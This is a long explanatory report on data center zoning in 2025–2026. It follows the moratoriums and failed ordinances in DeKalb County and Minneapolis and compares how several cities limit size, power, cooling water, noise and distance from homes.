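| October 14, 2025 | December 16, 2025 | Time for staff and the public to finish the draft rules |
| December 16, 2025 | June 23, 2026 | Unanimous, after a motion for 12 months failed 4–3 |
| June 9, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | 5–2 |

Commissioner Ted Terry proposed the 12 months so the county could study health and environmental effects. The six-month extension did not include money for that study. Terry said afterward that if the board approved the rules in January, there would be little reason to keep the moratorium for another five months.

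### Four drafts

In August, DeKalb County's five community councils, which advise on zoning, reviewed the county's data center zoning proposal. Two recommended denial and three wanted more time. The September draft (DeKalb County, 2025) allowed data centers in two industrial districts and one office district. In November, staff added a second office district, though many residents wanted no data centers at all. The planning commission approved that version 5–0, with one abstention.

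The board moved more slowly. On November 20 it postponed its decision until December 16, at a meeting where officials asked police to remove some opponents, according to *DeKalb County delays final vote on data-center rules* (2025) by the local blog PRISM DeKalb. On January 27, 2026, the board had a revised draft that staff recommended approving, but it voted unanimously to wait until May 12. Commissioner Robert Patrick wanted to see what state lawmakers would do about data centers first, PRISM DeKalb reported.

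The January text from DeKalb County (2026) sorts data centers into five classes. DeKalb calls conditional use approval a special land use permit.

| Class | Floor area | Substation | How approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | Under 2,000 square feet | Not mentioned | Part of another use in the two office districts |
| Minor | Under 20,000 square feet | None | By right in industrial districts; special permit in office districts |
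| Medium | 20,000 to 99,999 square feet | Optional | Same as minor |
| Major | 100,000 to 499,999 square feet | Has one | Special permit, industrial districts only |
| Campus | 500,000 square feet or more | Not mentioned | Same as major |

The floor area includes outdoor equipment yards and substations, so a developer could not qualify for a smaller class by moving machinery outside. But the substation column creates a problem like the one in New Orleans' July draft. A 150,000-square-foot data center supplied by an off-site substation would be too big for the medium class but would lack the substation required for the major class.

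No class of data center has a power limit. At the staff's figure of up to 150 watts per square foot, a medium data center could draw 15 MW, and it would not have needed a hearing in an industrial district. Bommarito's figures for very large data centers are higher.

The draft required data centers in industrial districts to be at least 500 feet from residential or mixed-use land and from county parks and trails. The distance fell to 300 feet where a major road ran along the property line, and the board could reduce it further in a special permit. Noise at the property line could not exceed 65 decibels by day or 55 at night. Cooling had to be closed-loop, without evaporation. DeKalb depends on a single water source, and staff wrote that hyperscale data centers can use 550,000 gallons a day.

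Applicants also had to submit studies or plans on noise, water, energy, lighting, transmission lines, trees, stormwater and sewers. The water plan had to show that the project would not significantly strain the county's supply, and the energy plan had to show how renewable or other sustainable sources would offset at least 10 percent of the power used. Before clearing land, applicants needed written confirmation that the power company had agreed to serve the site.

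By June, staff had increased the draft's required distance from homes to 750 feet and added a special permit requirement for any data center over 20,000 square feet, AJC reported. They also capped campuses on developed land at 1 million square feet. WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026) adds that the draft restricted data centers to industrial areas, so staff had apparently dropped the office districts.

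If the developer with the square 40-acre site beside a subdivision had applied in DeKalb, a 500-foot setback along the subdivision would have left about 25 acres to build on, and a 750-foot setback about 17. A one-story, 250,000-square-foot building covers less than six acres, so it would still have fit. But driveways, parking lots and everything else would have had to fit in the same area, because the January draft measured the distance from the nearest improvement of any kind.

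The cap was probably a response to an exemption in the January text, which would have let a developer turn a disused industrial site into a data center of any size with only staff approval instead of a special permit. No part of the site could be within 500 feet of homes (300 feet if they were across a major road), and the new buildings could not be much bigger than the old ones. A cap of 1 million square feet is still very high. A developer had proposed a campus of that size in the Ellenwood area of southwest DeKalb, and it was the project that worried many residents most.

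### The vote of June 23

On the morning of June 23, the board deferred the draft to August 11. Late that afternoon, commissioners Mereda Davis Johnson and Robert Patrick moved to reconsider the deferral, and the board unanimously denied the draft. Davis Johnson said both she and the public wanted a denial, while Patrick gave no explanation.

At least a dozen residents had spoken against the draft that morning, and nobody had spoken for it. Several said it would not protect them. Others had not had time to read it because the county had published it less than a week earlier. One community council had asked for a delay in October 2025 because it had no final draft to review. More time would not have satisfied Gina Mangham, who told the board, "We do not want data centers in DeKalb County, period."

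So the draft failed because its opponents thought it was too weak, even though it had become stricter than some earlier demands. In December, Terry had asked for a 500-foot buffer and a special permit for every data center, according to PRISM DeKalb (2025). The June draft required a wider buffer than he had requested and a special permit for all but the smallest data centers.

Three commissioners, LaDena Bolton, Nicole Massiah and Chakira Johnson, had said early in the meeting that they supported amending the code. "In order to say no to a data center, we have to define them," Bolton said, much as JP Morrell had argued in New Orleans. All three then voted to deny the draft. The August 11 date would have left seven weeks of the moratorium to revise it. After the denial, the county had no draft before the board. In DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment Update*, the planning department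 said it hoped its work would be a foundation for future rules.

### What applied in DeKalb after the denial

The denial did not end the moratorium, which was still in force on July 2, according to *DeKalb County data center freeze extended* (Dukes, 2026). New applications could not advance until September 30. Under the extension resolution proposed in December (DeKalb County, 2025), officials could neither grant nor deny permits during the moratorium.

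It is unclear whether the moratorium lapsed on September 30. The county does not appear to have announced a fourth extension or adopted rules since. If it did lapse, the old code applies again, and in Bolton's words data centers "do not exist" in it. That may not keep them out, since staff evidently did not read the omission as a ban. In January, they warned that without standards, data centers could be built in unsuitable places. An official would have to decide which listed use a data center resembles, and no data center rule would require 750 feet, closed-loop cooling or a noise study.

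This matters more in DeKalb than in a place with no applicants, because developers had proposed several facilities in the southwest of the county, Dukes reported. Residents who wanted a complete ban defeated the draft but did not get a ban. They would be better off than under the June draft only if officials or judges decide that the old code prohibits data centers, or if the board refuses each project that needs its vote.

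Another extension would carry legal risk. Georgia's highest court requires a moratorium to be "truly temporary," and each extension made that harder to claim. By September 30, the pause had lasted almost 15 months. The county could defend the 2025 extensions fairly well, since staff were revising drafts and the planning commission was voting on them. The wait that began in January is harder to justify, because the board had a finished draft and chose to see what the state would do. Madison says it could not extend its own moratorium for that purpose.

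The record is weakest for the 14 weeks after June 23, when the board could say it was deciding what to do next but no longer had a draft to finish. Terry had told residents in December that the county could not legally make the moratorium permanent because of "constitutional issues," AJC reported. Another extension without a draft would look much like the permanent moratorium he ruled out. Because officials could not deny an application during the pause, a developer who sued would have had little to challenge except the moratorium itself.

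The board could reduce the risk by starting a new amendment and paying for the impact study that it did not fund in December. Both steps would give a judge some reason to believe that the pause, which has already lasted 15 months, will end.

### Six months in Minneapolis

The Minneapolis moratorium began on May 21, 2026. Council member Jamison Whiting's *5.21.26 Scorecard* (2026) explains that the city's zoning moratoriums take effect when the council introduces them, so developers had no chance to file between introduction and final passage. The council gave final approval in a 7–5 vote on June 25, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium* (2026).

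The sponsors, Aurin Chowdhury and Jason Chavez, had proposed a one-year pause with no exemption for downtown. To win enough votes, Chowdhury accepted an amendment from Jamal Osman that cut the pause to six months and exempted downtown data centers of up to 350,000 square feet. The amended version passed 8–5. Minnesota law allows a first term of 12 months, so the pause as originally proposed would have lasted until May 2027, and a veto in November would have mattered much less.

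The downtown exemption was about taxes. Empty office towers have lost value since the pandemic, which shifts more of the property tax onto homeowners. Whiting pointed to the Sleep Number building, which was valued at $30 million but sold for $235 million because of its data center capabilities. Council President Elliott Payne told Axios that some predictions of a downtown rescue felt like "wish-casting."

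The exemption was generous, since a 350,000-square-foot data center would draw 70 to 140 MW by Bommarito's figures for very large data centers. However, Whiting wrote that data centers in city centers are usually smaller and do less AI work. The old code still applied to downtown projects from the start of the pause.

In August, Mayor Jacob Frey's administration proposed allowing data centers throughout downtown. Elsewhere, developers could have applied to build them in an overlay district, an extra layer of zoning covering most major commercial corridors. *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis* (2026), a newsletter from a council member who opposes all data centers, objected that under this plan the council could not legally reject a downtown project just because residents opposed it.

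### The ordinance and the veto

The ordinance of November 12 was much narrower. It limited new data centers to existing buildings in two downtown zoning districts and required the council to approve each one, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). Members added the approval requirement on the day of the vote. The ordinance passed 7–6, two votes short of the nine needed to override a veto.

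Members who wanted a ban accepted this as their second choice. Chowdhury said a vote on each project would let the council consider a data center's purpose, such as AI surveillance. Osman opposed the requirement because he expected Frey to veto it. The head of the Minneapolis Downtown Council, a business group, then called for a veto (Pofahl, 2026, *Minneapolis Downtown Council CEO calls for veto of data center ordinance*).

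Frey vetoed the ordinance on November 19. He objected to the limit to existing buildings and to the case-by-case votes, which he argued would lead to "arbitrary rule making." He wrote that the ordinance would "result in a de facto ban," as MPR News' *Minneapolis mayor vetoes council's data center ordinance* (2026) reported. He offered to sign the framework that staff originally presented, which he called one of the strictest in the country.

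"De facto ban" is probably too strong. If a project needed a simple majority of the 13 members, the six who voted against the ordinance would have needed only one more vote to approve it. Whiting, who voted for the ordinance, had praised downtown data centers in May for their tax revenue and union jobs. The limit to existing buildings also fits the argument that data center supporters made. Elizabeth Shaffer, who voted no, spoke of "a handful of small data centers in empty buildings."

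Frey's worry about arbitrary decisions has more merit. Aurora's council also votes on each data center, but it compares the project against detailed written standards. If the Minneapolis council refused a building because of what its computers were used for, it would be judging the customer more than the land use, and a developer could well challenge that. Written criteria would have answered much of this objection while keeping the council's vote.

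### The replacement due on December 17

The council failed to override the veto on November 20. The same day, it sent a new ordinance to the planning commission, which will hold a hearing on December 14, according to the City of Minneapolis. The council expects to vote on December 17. The report accompanying CBS News' *After mayor rejects Minneapolis data center regulations ordinance, city council takes step* describes a new deal that would allow data centers only downtown, cap their size and drop the council vote on each project. Those terms would remove Frey's main objection and keep data centers off the commercial corridors in his administration's August plan.

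The city also wants to define data centers and require developers to report their planned energy and water use. It says Minnesota cities cannot set their own rules for building systems because the state building code controls them. That means Minneapolis probably could not adopt a cooling requirement like DeKalb's, whichever side wins the argument over council votes.

The moratorium expired the day after the failed override, so Minneapolis will have neither a pause nor new rules for at least 26 days. Little changed downtown, because data centers of up to 350,000 square feet were already exempt there. Outside downtown, developers can again apply under a code that does not define data centers, and staff have to fit each project into an existing category. Developers seem to think that is possible. One had planned to buy the Star Tribune newspaper's former printing plant, in the North Loop neighborhood,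 but withdrew because of a public backlash.

The gap should do little harm if the December vote succeeds, because under Minnesota's 60-day rule a request filed on November 23 would not be approved by default until January 22. If the replacement also fails, the city would have to decide such a request under the old code or adopt another moratorium to suspend the deadline.

### When a pause ends without rules

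Residents persuaded DeKalb's board to reject the proposed rules because they thought them too weak, while the mayor of Minneapolis blocked that city's rules as too strict. The rejections left the old zoning codes as the fallback, although officials on both sides of the argument had agreed that the codes needed changing.

DeKalb also had more time, with 14 weeks left in its pause, but it had no draft to work on. Minneapolis had one day left, but it had a staff framework that the mayor had promised to sign, and the council immediately began a new ordinance. Minneapolis's position was easier to manage, even if its pause lapsed briefly, because its draft was close to adoption.

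The main danger after a moratorium lapses is that a developer will apply before new rules are in place. In a state where filing is enough for a vested right, a developer can apply the next morning and keep the old code for that site, even if the council adopts standards a week later. The local government can declare a new moratorium, but it then has to explain what it will do that it did not do during the first one. Minneapolis could point to a veto and a hearing already scheduled, while DeKalb would have to explain why its board rejected rules that had gone through four drafts and did not ask for a fifth.

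## How the new rules limit size, power, water and noise

The rejected drafts in DeKalb and Minneapolis used much the same measures as the rules in Aurora, Birmingham and elsewhere: caps on floor area or power, conditions on cooling, decibel limits, and minimum distances from homes. Officials choose these measures partly because staff can check them. Some closely track a data center's actual effects, but others stop doing so when the equipment changes.

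### Floor area and megawatts

As in Madison, floor area is easier to verify than power draw but is a weaker guide to a data center's effects. Floor area also seldom changes after construction, while power draw can rise whenever the operator replaces the computers.

To convert floor area into power, a city has to assume how densely the operator will pack the computers. Roswell's April study assumes about 6,700 square feet per MW, or 149 watts per square foot. At that ratio, the study's 134,000-square-foot data center would draw 20 MW. Birmingham's threshold for hyperscale, 200,000 square feet or 30 MW, has nearly the same ratio. New Orleans' July draft implies denser buildings. Its small class allows 5 MW in 20,000 square feet (4,000 per MW), and its medium class allows 20 MW in 100,000 (5,000 per MW). Bommarito's figures for very large data centers work out to 2,500 to 5,000 square feet per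 MW, so Roswell and Birmingham may be underestimating how much power a building will draw.

Where an ordinance sets both limits, dividing one by the other shows which will stop a project first. New Orleans' medium class allows an average of 200 watts per square foot. A less dense data center runs out of floor area first, and a denser one runs out of power:

- At 150 watts per square foot, a building reaches 100,000 square feet while drawing only 15 MW.
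- At 250 watts, it reaches 20 MW at 80,000 square feet.
- At 400 watts, it reaches 20 MW at 50,000 square feet.
- At 1,000 watts, it reaches 20 MW at 20,000 square feet.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) describes "rack-scale" designs for dense AI installations, in which the servers in a rack share power supplies and cooling. It projects that US data centers will use 649 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, up from 192 billion in 2024. Much of that growth will need new buildings, but operators can also put denser equipment into old ones.

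A ceiling on floor area alone therefore weakens over time. Madison's proposed maximum of 75,000 square feet allows about 11 MW at Roswell's ratio and 30 MW at the top of Bommarito's range. A ceiling in megawatts alone weakens less, but it allows a very large building with few computers in it, and staff then have to notice when the operator fills the remaining space. The City of Savannah addressed that case in its moratorium by pairing a 10 MW threshold with a separate rule for converting large warehouses.

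An ordinance that limits megawatts also has to specify how to measure them. Smith and colleagues distinguish a data center's power capacity, which is the power it can supply to its computing equipment, from its grid interconnection capacity, which is the maximum power requested from the utility, including cooling and a design margin. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025), the average US data center in 2023 used 1.4 times as much electricity as its computing equipment alone. At that ratio, a project with 15 MW of computing equipment would need about 21 MW in total. Under New Orleans' draft, a medium data center may "consume no more than 20 mw of power," so this project would meet the limit if staff counted only the computing equipment and exceed it if they counted the whole building.

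"Consume" could also refer to average or peak power draw. For 2030, Smith and colleagues assume 80 percent utilization for AI servers that train models but only 20 percent for those that answer users' requests, so a building's average draw may be far below its peak. The size of the requested grid connection would be a better basis for a limit because the utility has it in writing.

Seattle's June 2026 moratorium stops data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes, a unit utilities use to measure the total current and voltage a site needs. The New Orleans City Planning Commission's staff convert that limit to 16 to 18 MW. The conversion depends on how efficiently the equipment uses the current and voltage, and a site with modern power equipment could get close to the full 20 MW. Seattle's council acted after four companies apparently approached the city's electric utility about five large data centers.

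### Who pays for the electricity

A council cannot use zoning to decide who pays for the new lines and power plants that a data center needs. For Georgia Power's customers, the state's Public Service Commission mainly decides that. In January 2025, the commission adopted a rule that lets Georgia Power require longer contracts and minimum payments from new customers that need more than 100 MW. These terms are meant to keep other customers from having to cover the cost if a data center uses less power than planned or closes early. Georgia Power must submit these contracts to the commission for review.

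The 100 MW threshold is far above most limits in local ordinances, and the rule would not apply to a 60 MW data center. It also does not bind the electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities that serve much of Georgia, because the commission does not set their rates. A 900 MW campus like Project Sail would come under the rule if it bought power from Georgia Power.

Texas has a similar mismatch. The state defines a large electricity user as one that needs at least 75 MW, according to News From The States, but the ten data centers that Austin's electric utility supplied in August 2026 each needed between 1 and 20 MW.

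Fort Worth's *Data Centers* page includes a commission's list of what a Texas city can control: zoning, noise, lighting, economic incentives and "terms of its own water service." State and regional bodies control the electric grid, air permits and statewide water policy. A city that sells water may be able to cap a data center's water use in the service contract even if it could not do so in the zoning code.

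### Cooling water and the figure in Roswell's study

An evaporative system usually passes warm water through a stream of air in a cooling tower. Some of the water evaporates, carrying heat away, and the operator has to replace the lost water. A closed-loop system reuses its liquid, so it needs little new water once full. If fans and chillers then release the heat into the air without evaporating water, which is called dry cooling, the site saves water but uses more electricity. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, cite new data center campuses in Louisiana, where evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling when summer demand on the grid is highest.

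The term "closed-loop" can mislead a council, because the liquid that cools the computers may circulate in a closed loop while a cooling tower outside evaporates water to cool that loop. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory describes a common design for liquid-cooled AI servers that works this way and uses "substantial amounts of water." An ordinance that requires closed-loop cooling should also rule out evaporation at the last step, as DeKalb's draft did. The county's *Data Center Text Amendment* page allowed an exception for other equipment that reduced water use, if the county's watershed department approved it.

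Roswell's study cites the laboratory's report for a figure of 1.2 gallons of water per kilowatt-hour. In the report, that figure (given as 4.52 liters) is the national average for water that power plants consume to generate a data center's electricity. Almost none of it would come from Roswell's pipes. For the study's example of a 20 MW site, that rate comes to 24,000 gallons an hour, or 576,000 gallons a day.

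The laboratory's average for water used on site was just over 0.36 liters, or about a tenth of a gallon, per kilowatt-hour of electricity used for computing. At that rate, a 20 MW site would use about 1,900 gallons an hour, or 46,000 gallons a day, which is 8 percent of the amount the power plant figure gives. The laboratory's national totals, 66 billion liters of water and 176 billion kilowatt-hours for everything in the buildings, yield about 0.375 liters per kilowatt-hour of total electricity. The site would then use about 2,000 gallons an hour, so the correction is nearly the same whether the 20 MW covers only computing or everything in the buildings.

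EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electric power industry, uses the same average and gets a figure of similar scale, 340,000 gallons a day for a 150 MW data center. But it also found reported values for individual sites from 0.1 to 9 liters per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, a 20 MW site could use from 13,000 to 1.1 million gallons a day. Cooling design is a much better guide to a particular project's water use than the average. The Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District (2026) estimates that a closed-loop data center in metro Atlanta typically needs 5,000 to 50,000 gallons a day, while developers have requested as much as 9 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling. One such request fell to 390,000 gallons a day after the developer switched to a closed loop.

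Despite Roswell's error, its staff's recommendation of closed-loop cooling still holds, because an evaporative site could use far more than 46,000 gallons a day in a drought-prone region. But a council that based a limit on the wrong figure would set it about twelve times too high.

City of Austin's *Data Center Environmental Management* (2026), a commission's recommendation to the city, contains a different mistake. It puts the water use of US data centers at 66 billion gallons a year, a figure that seems to come from the laboratory's total of 66 billion liters, or 17.4 billion gallons.

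#### The hottest day of the year

A water utility has to size its pumps and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, so even a correct daily average can mislead it. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather. Han and colleagues found that a data center's water use on its peak day is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. At six times the average, the 20 MW site would need about 274,000 gallons on its peak day.

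Covington, Georgia, which paused data centers in January, is in Newton County, where one planned data center requested 6 million gallons of water a day, possibly all of the county's spare supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority said, according to Han and colleagues. Birmingham requires proof of capacity before development and asks hyperscale developers to estimate their annual water use. Annual figures don't show peak use, which Han and colleagues recommend that operators also report. They estimate that data centers evaporate about 75 percent of the water they take, compared with 12 percent for a public system's other customers, so a much smaller share returns through the sewers for use downstream.

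#### Trading water for electricity

When a city requires dry cooling, data centers use less water on site but more electricity, which also takes water to generate. Power plants use a national average of 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour. If dry cooling saves the average 0.36 liters on site per kilowatt-hour, an 8 percent increase in electricity use would cancel the saving. A site with large cooling towers might save 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, and electricity use would have to rise 40 percent to cancel that. The result also depends on the local grid, since nuclear plants need far more water than solar farms.

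Overall, power plants use about 12 times as much water to supply data centers as the centers use for cooling on site, according to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, notes that reports of data center water use often leave out the water used at power plants. A city with a strained water system may still reasonably prefer that the water evaporate at a distant plant. Aurora is the only place here that limits both water and total energy use, so a developer cannot meet the water limit by using unlimited electricity.

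### Why a hum can pass a noise test

The dBA scale gives low frequencies less weight because people hear them less well. It subtracts about 16 decibels at 125 hertz, close to the hum of a transformer, and 26 decibels at 63 hertz, a low rumble, so a 63-hertz tone at 76 decibels reads as only 50 dBA. C-weighting, another sound meter setting, subtracts less than one decibel at these frequencies and would show the same tone at about 75. An inspector who finds a wide gap between the two readings can tell that much of the noise is low-frequency.

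DeKalb's rejected draft required measurements on both scales, which would have helped document complaints like those from CyrusOne's neighbors in Aurora. The C-weighted reading also matters indoors, where someone in bed may hear only the rumble because walls and windows block high frequencies better than low ones.

Aurora measures noise at the data center's property line, as did DeKalb's draft. How strict such a limit is depends on where the equipment and the homes are. Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a chiller produces 65 dBA at a property line 100 feet away, a home at the line would get 65 dBA and a home 600 feet from the chiller would get about 49. Sound from a long row of chillers fades more slowly at first, so the noise study has to model the whole row.

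The result of a noise test depends on when it takes place, because cooling fans run fastest on hot days when the computers are busy. A test on a cool day in a half-empty building can record noise far below the worst level. Aurora requires new data centers to be tested at full operation, which accounts for the computers' workload but not the weather. Birmingham requires a second noise study after construction, which would be more informative if the operator had installed most of its computers by then.

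Backup generators are louder than fans but run much less often. Operators have to test them regularly. Each doubling of the number of equally loud engines adds 3 decibels, so eight generators together are 9 decibels louder than one. Aurora lets operators test only two at a time, which limits the increase to 3 decibels, and it allows tests only on weekdays and not in the evening. In a blackout, all eight would run at once, at any hour.

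#### A steady 50 dBA

Roswell's current code allows 60 dBA at night, DeKalb's January draft allowed 55, and the settlement in Saline Township allows 55 decibels at the property lines. A data center producing a steady 50 dBA would meet all three limits but could still keep people awake. A quiet suburb can fall to 40 dBA or less at night, and most people hear a sound 10 decibels higher as roughly twice as loud. Cooling equipment can also run for months without the gaps that traffic noise has at the same level.

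Federal noise guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency uses a day-night average, which adds 10 decibels to any sound between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. before averaging the whole day. A constant sound of 50 dBA scores 56 on this scale, just over the 55 that the agency identified in 1974 as the level that protects people outdoors from annoyance and interference with activities. A constant 46 dBA, Aurora's night limit, scores 52. The scale doesn't account for the extra irritation of a pure tone or a low hum.

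Roswell's staff proposed a noise limit of about 50 dBA at the property line. Under that limit, the noise at homes several hundred feet beyond the line would probably be close to the ordinary night background. If bedrooms were just across the line, the city should expect complaints even about an operator that followed the rule.

### One building under each set of rules

Suppose a developer plans an 80,000-square-foot data center in an industrial district, 600 feet from the nearest homes. It would draw 15 MW in total, or about 188 watts per square foot. The table shows the main limits in each place and how they would apply to this building.

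| Place and text | Size and power | Water | Noise | Distance from homes | The 80,000-square-foot building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, July draft | Medium class up to 100,000 square feet and 20 MW | Utility review, no fixed limit | Estimate, no decibel limit | 500 feet from residential zoning | May seek conditional use |
| Roswell, staff recommendations | Size classes; fire review above 300,000 square feet or 7.5 MW | Closed-loop | Near 50 dBA | Wider buffers | Fire review; conditional use if in a larger class |
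| Madison, proposed ordinance | Ban above 75,000 square feet; no power limit | No limit | Plan to meet the existing noise ordinance | 500 feet for the largest class | Banned |
| Aurora, adopted rules | Total energy at most 1.2 times computing energy | 0.2 liters of drinking water per kilowatt-hour | 56 dBA by day, 46 at night | 1,000 feet for ground equipment, 1,500 for rooftop chillers | May seek conditional use if the equipment is far enough away |
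| Birmingham, adopted ordinance | Hyperscale above 200,000 square feet or 30 MW | Closed-loop for hyperscale | Studies before and after construction for hyperscale | 500 feet for hyperscale in most districts | Not hyperscale, so the 20 conditions do not apply |
| DeKalb, rejected June draft | Special permit above 20,000 square feet; no power limit | Closed-loop in most cases | 65 decibels by day, 55 at night in the January draft | 750 feet | Too close |

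The City of Saline would reject the developer's building at any size because of its moratorium. Minneapolis would too, under either the vetoed ordinance or its reported replacement, because the site is not downtown.

The developer could easily avoid Madison's ban by cutting 5,000 square feet, which would bring the building into the largest permitted class with its full 15 MW. The change would not benefit the neighbors. New Orleans' council proposal of December 3 bans data centers larger than 80,000 square feet, so the building, at exactly that size, could proceed to a conditional use hearing there.

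Under DeKalb's January draft, the building would have been a medium data center, allowed by right in an industrial district if it met the standards, and its distance of 600 feet would have exceeded the minimum. Under the draft five months later, the same developer would have needed a special permit and another 150 feet. The measuring point could matter too. New Orleans measures from residentially zoned property, which may begin at the back fence rather than the house. If the yards behind the nearest homes were more than 100 feet deep, a building 600 feet from the houses would be less than 500 feet from the residential zone.

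Aurora's rules would affect the site's layout more than the building. Rooftop chillers would not be allowed because the building would be only 600 feet from the homes. If the data center had one story and a square floor plan, each side would be about 283 feet long and the far wall would be 883 feet from the homes. The developer could put chillers and generators on the ground behind the building, but they would have to be at least 1,000 feet from the homes, or 117 feet beyond the far wall. The equipment might then be close to the rear property line, where its noise would also have to stay within 46 dBA at night. At least 12.5 of the 15 MW would have to go to computing, and the site could use no more than about 16,000 gallons of drinking water a day.

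Suppose the operator replaces its computers a few years later and the building's power draw rises to 32 MW, with no change in floor area. Under New Orleans' July draft, the building would fall between classes and the operator would need new approval. In Birmingham, it would become a hyperscale data center. The slightly smaller version in Madison would draw 30 MW at the same density and stay in the same class.

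### Austin's standard and a model ordinance

On December 3, the Austin City Council approved regulations for large-scale data centers with a "no negative impact" standard, according to Austin Current's *Austin approves regulations for large-scale data centers, sets 'no negative impact' standard* (2026). A developer can calculate whether a project meets a square-foot limit before buying land, but whether it meets an impact standard depends on a judgment about how it would affect the people and systems around it.

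This has an advantage over Madison's approach because officials could judge a compact 30 MW building by its heat, noise and load, even if it occupied no more land than a 10 MW one. It also suits a city with little experience to base its numbers on. In August, News From The States reported that Austin had no large-scale AI data centers yet. City staff had proposed creating a category of high-impact data centers, possibly requiring further city approval, and adding new requirements on water, noise, heat and lighting.

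Every data center draws some power and makes some noise, so a literal reading of "no negative impact" would prohibit them all. Austin Current describes the new definitions as a possible step toward a ban. A looser reading might let a developer offset the harm, for example by paying for a new water main. The baseline matters just as much, because fifty dBA would have an obvious effect on a quiet street and little on a house beside a highway. Staff will probably need limits in decibels and gallons to apply the standard consistently. Without them, a developer who is turned down could complain of arbitrary decisions, as the mayor of Minneapolis did.

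Austin owns its electric utility, Austin Energy, so it can get good information about data centers' electrical load. However, the City of Austin's *Resolution 20250424-055 Final Report* notes that the utility has "an obligation to serve customers" in its area. The city would have a stronger basis for refusing a project under its land use rules than for having Austin Energy decline to connect it.

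Lawton, Oklahoma, combines a much narrower impact test with a power threshold. A data center under 2 MW is allowed by right in industrial districts if the electric company confirms in writing that it can serve the site without harming service to existing customers, according to the New Orleans City Planning Commission. Larger ones need special approval and can go only in the heavy industrial district. Because one company assesses one kind of harm, the developer of a small data center knows exactly what to obtain. The test doesn't cover noise, and the electric company has some reason to approve the site because it earns money from the new customer.

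PennFuture, a Pennsylvania environmental group, has written a model ordinance that towns can adapt. The New Orleans planners, who reviewed it, describe detailed rules on sound and vibration, with test methods and decibel limits, along with landscaping standards and confirmation that power and water are available. This helps small towns that cannot afford an acoustics consultant. Parts of the text are placeholders, though, so a town still has to choose its own specifics. A planner who used Roswell's 1.2 gallons as the water limit would be using the wrong number.

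PennFuture's model sorts data centers only into primary and accessory uses, without classes for floor area, power or water. New Orleans' staff, by contrast, used four classes in July but included no decibel limit. The 80,000-square-foot building and a campus the size of Meta's Hyperion would both be primary uses under PennFuture's model, so a town that wanted to treat them differently would have to add size and power classes itself.
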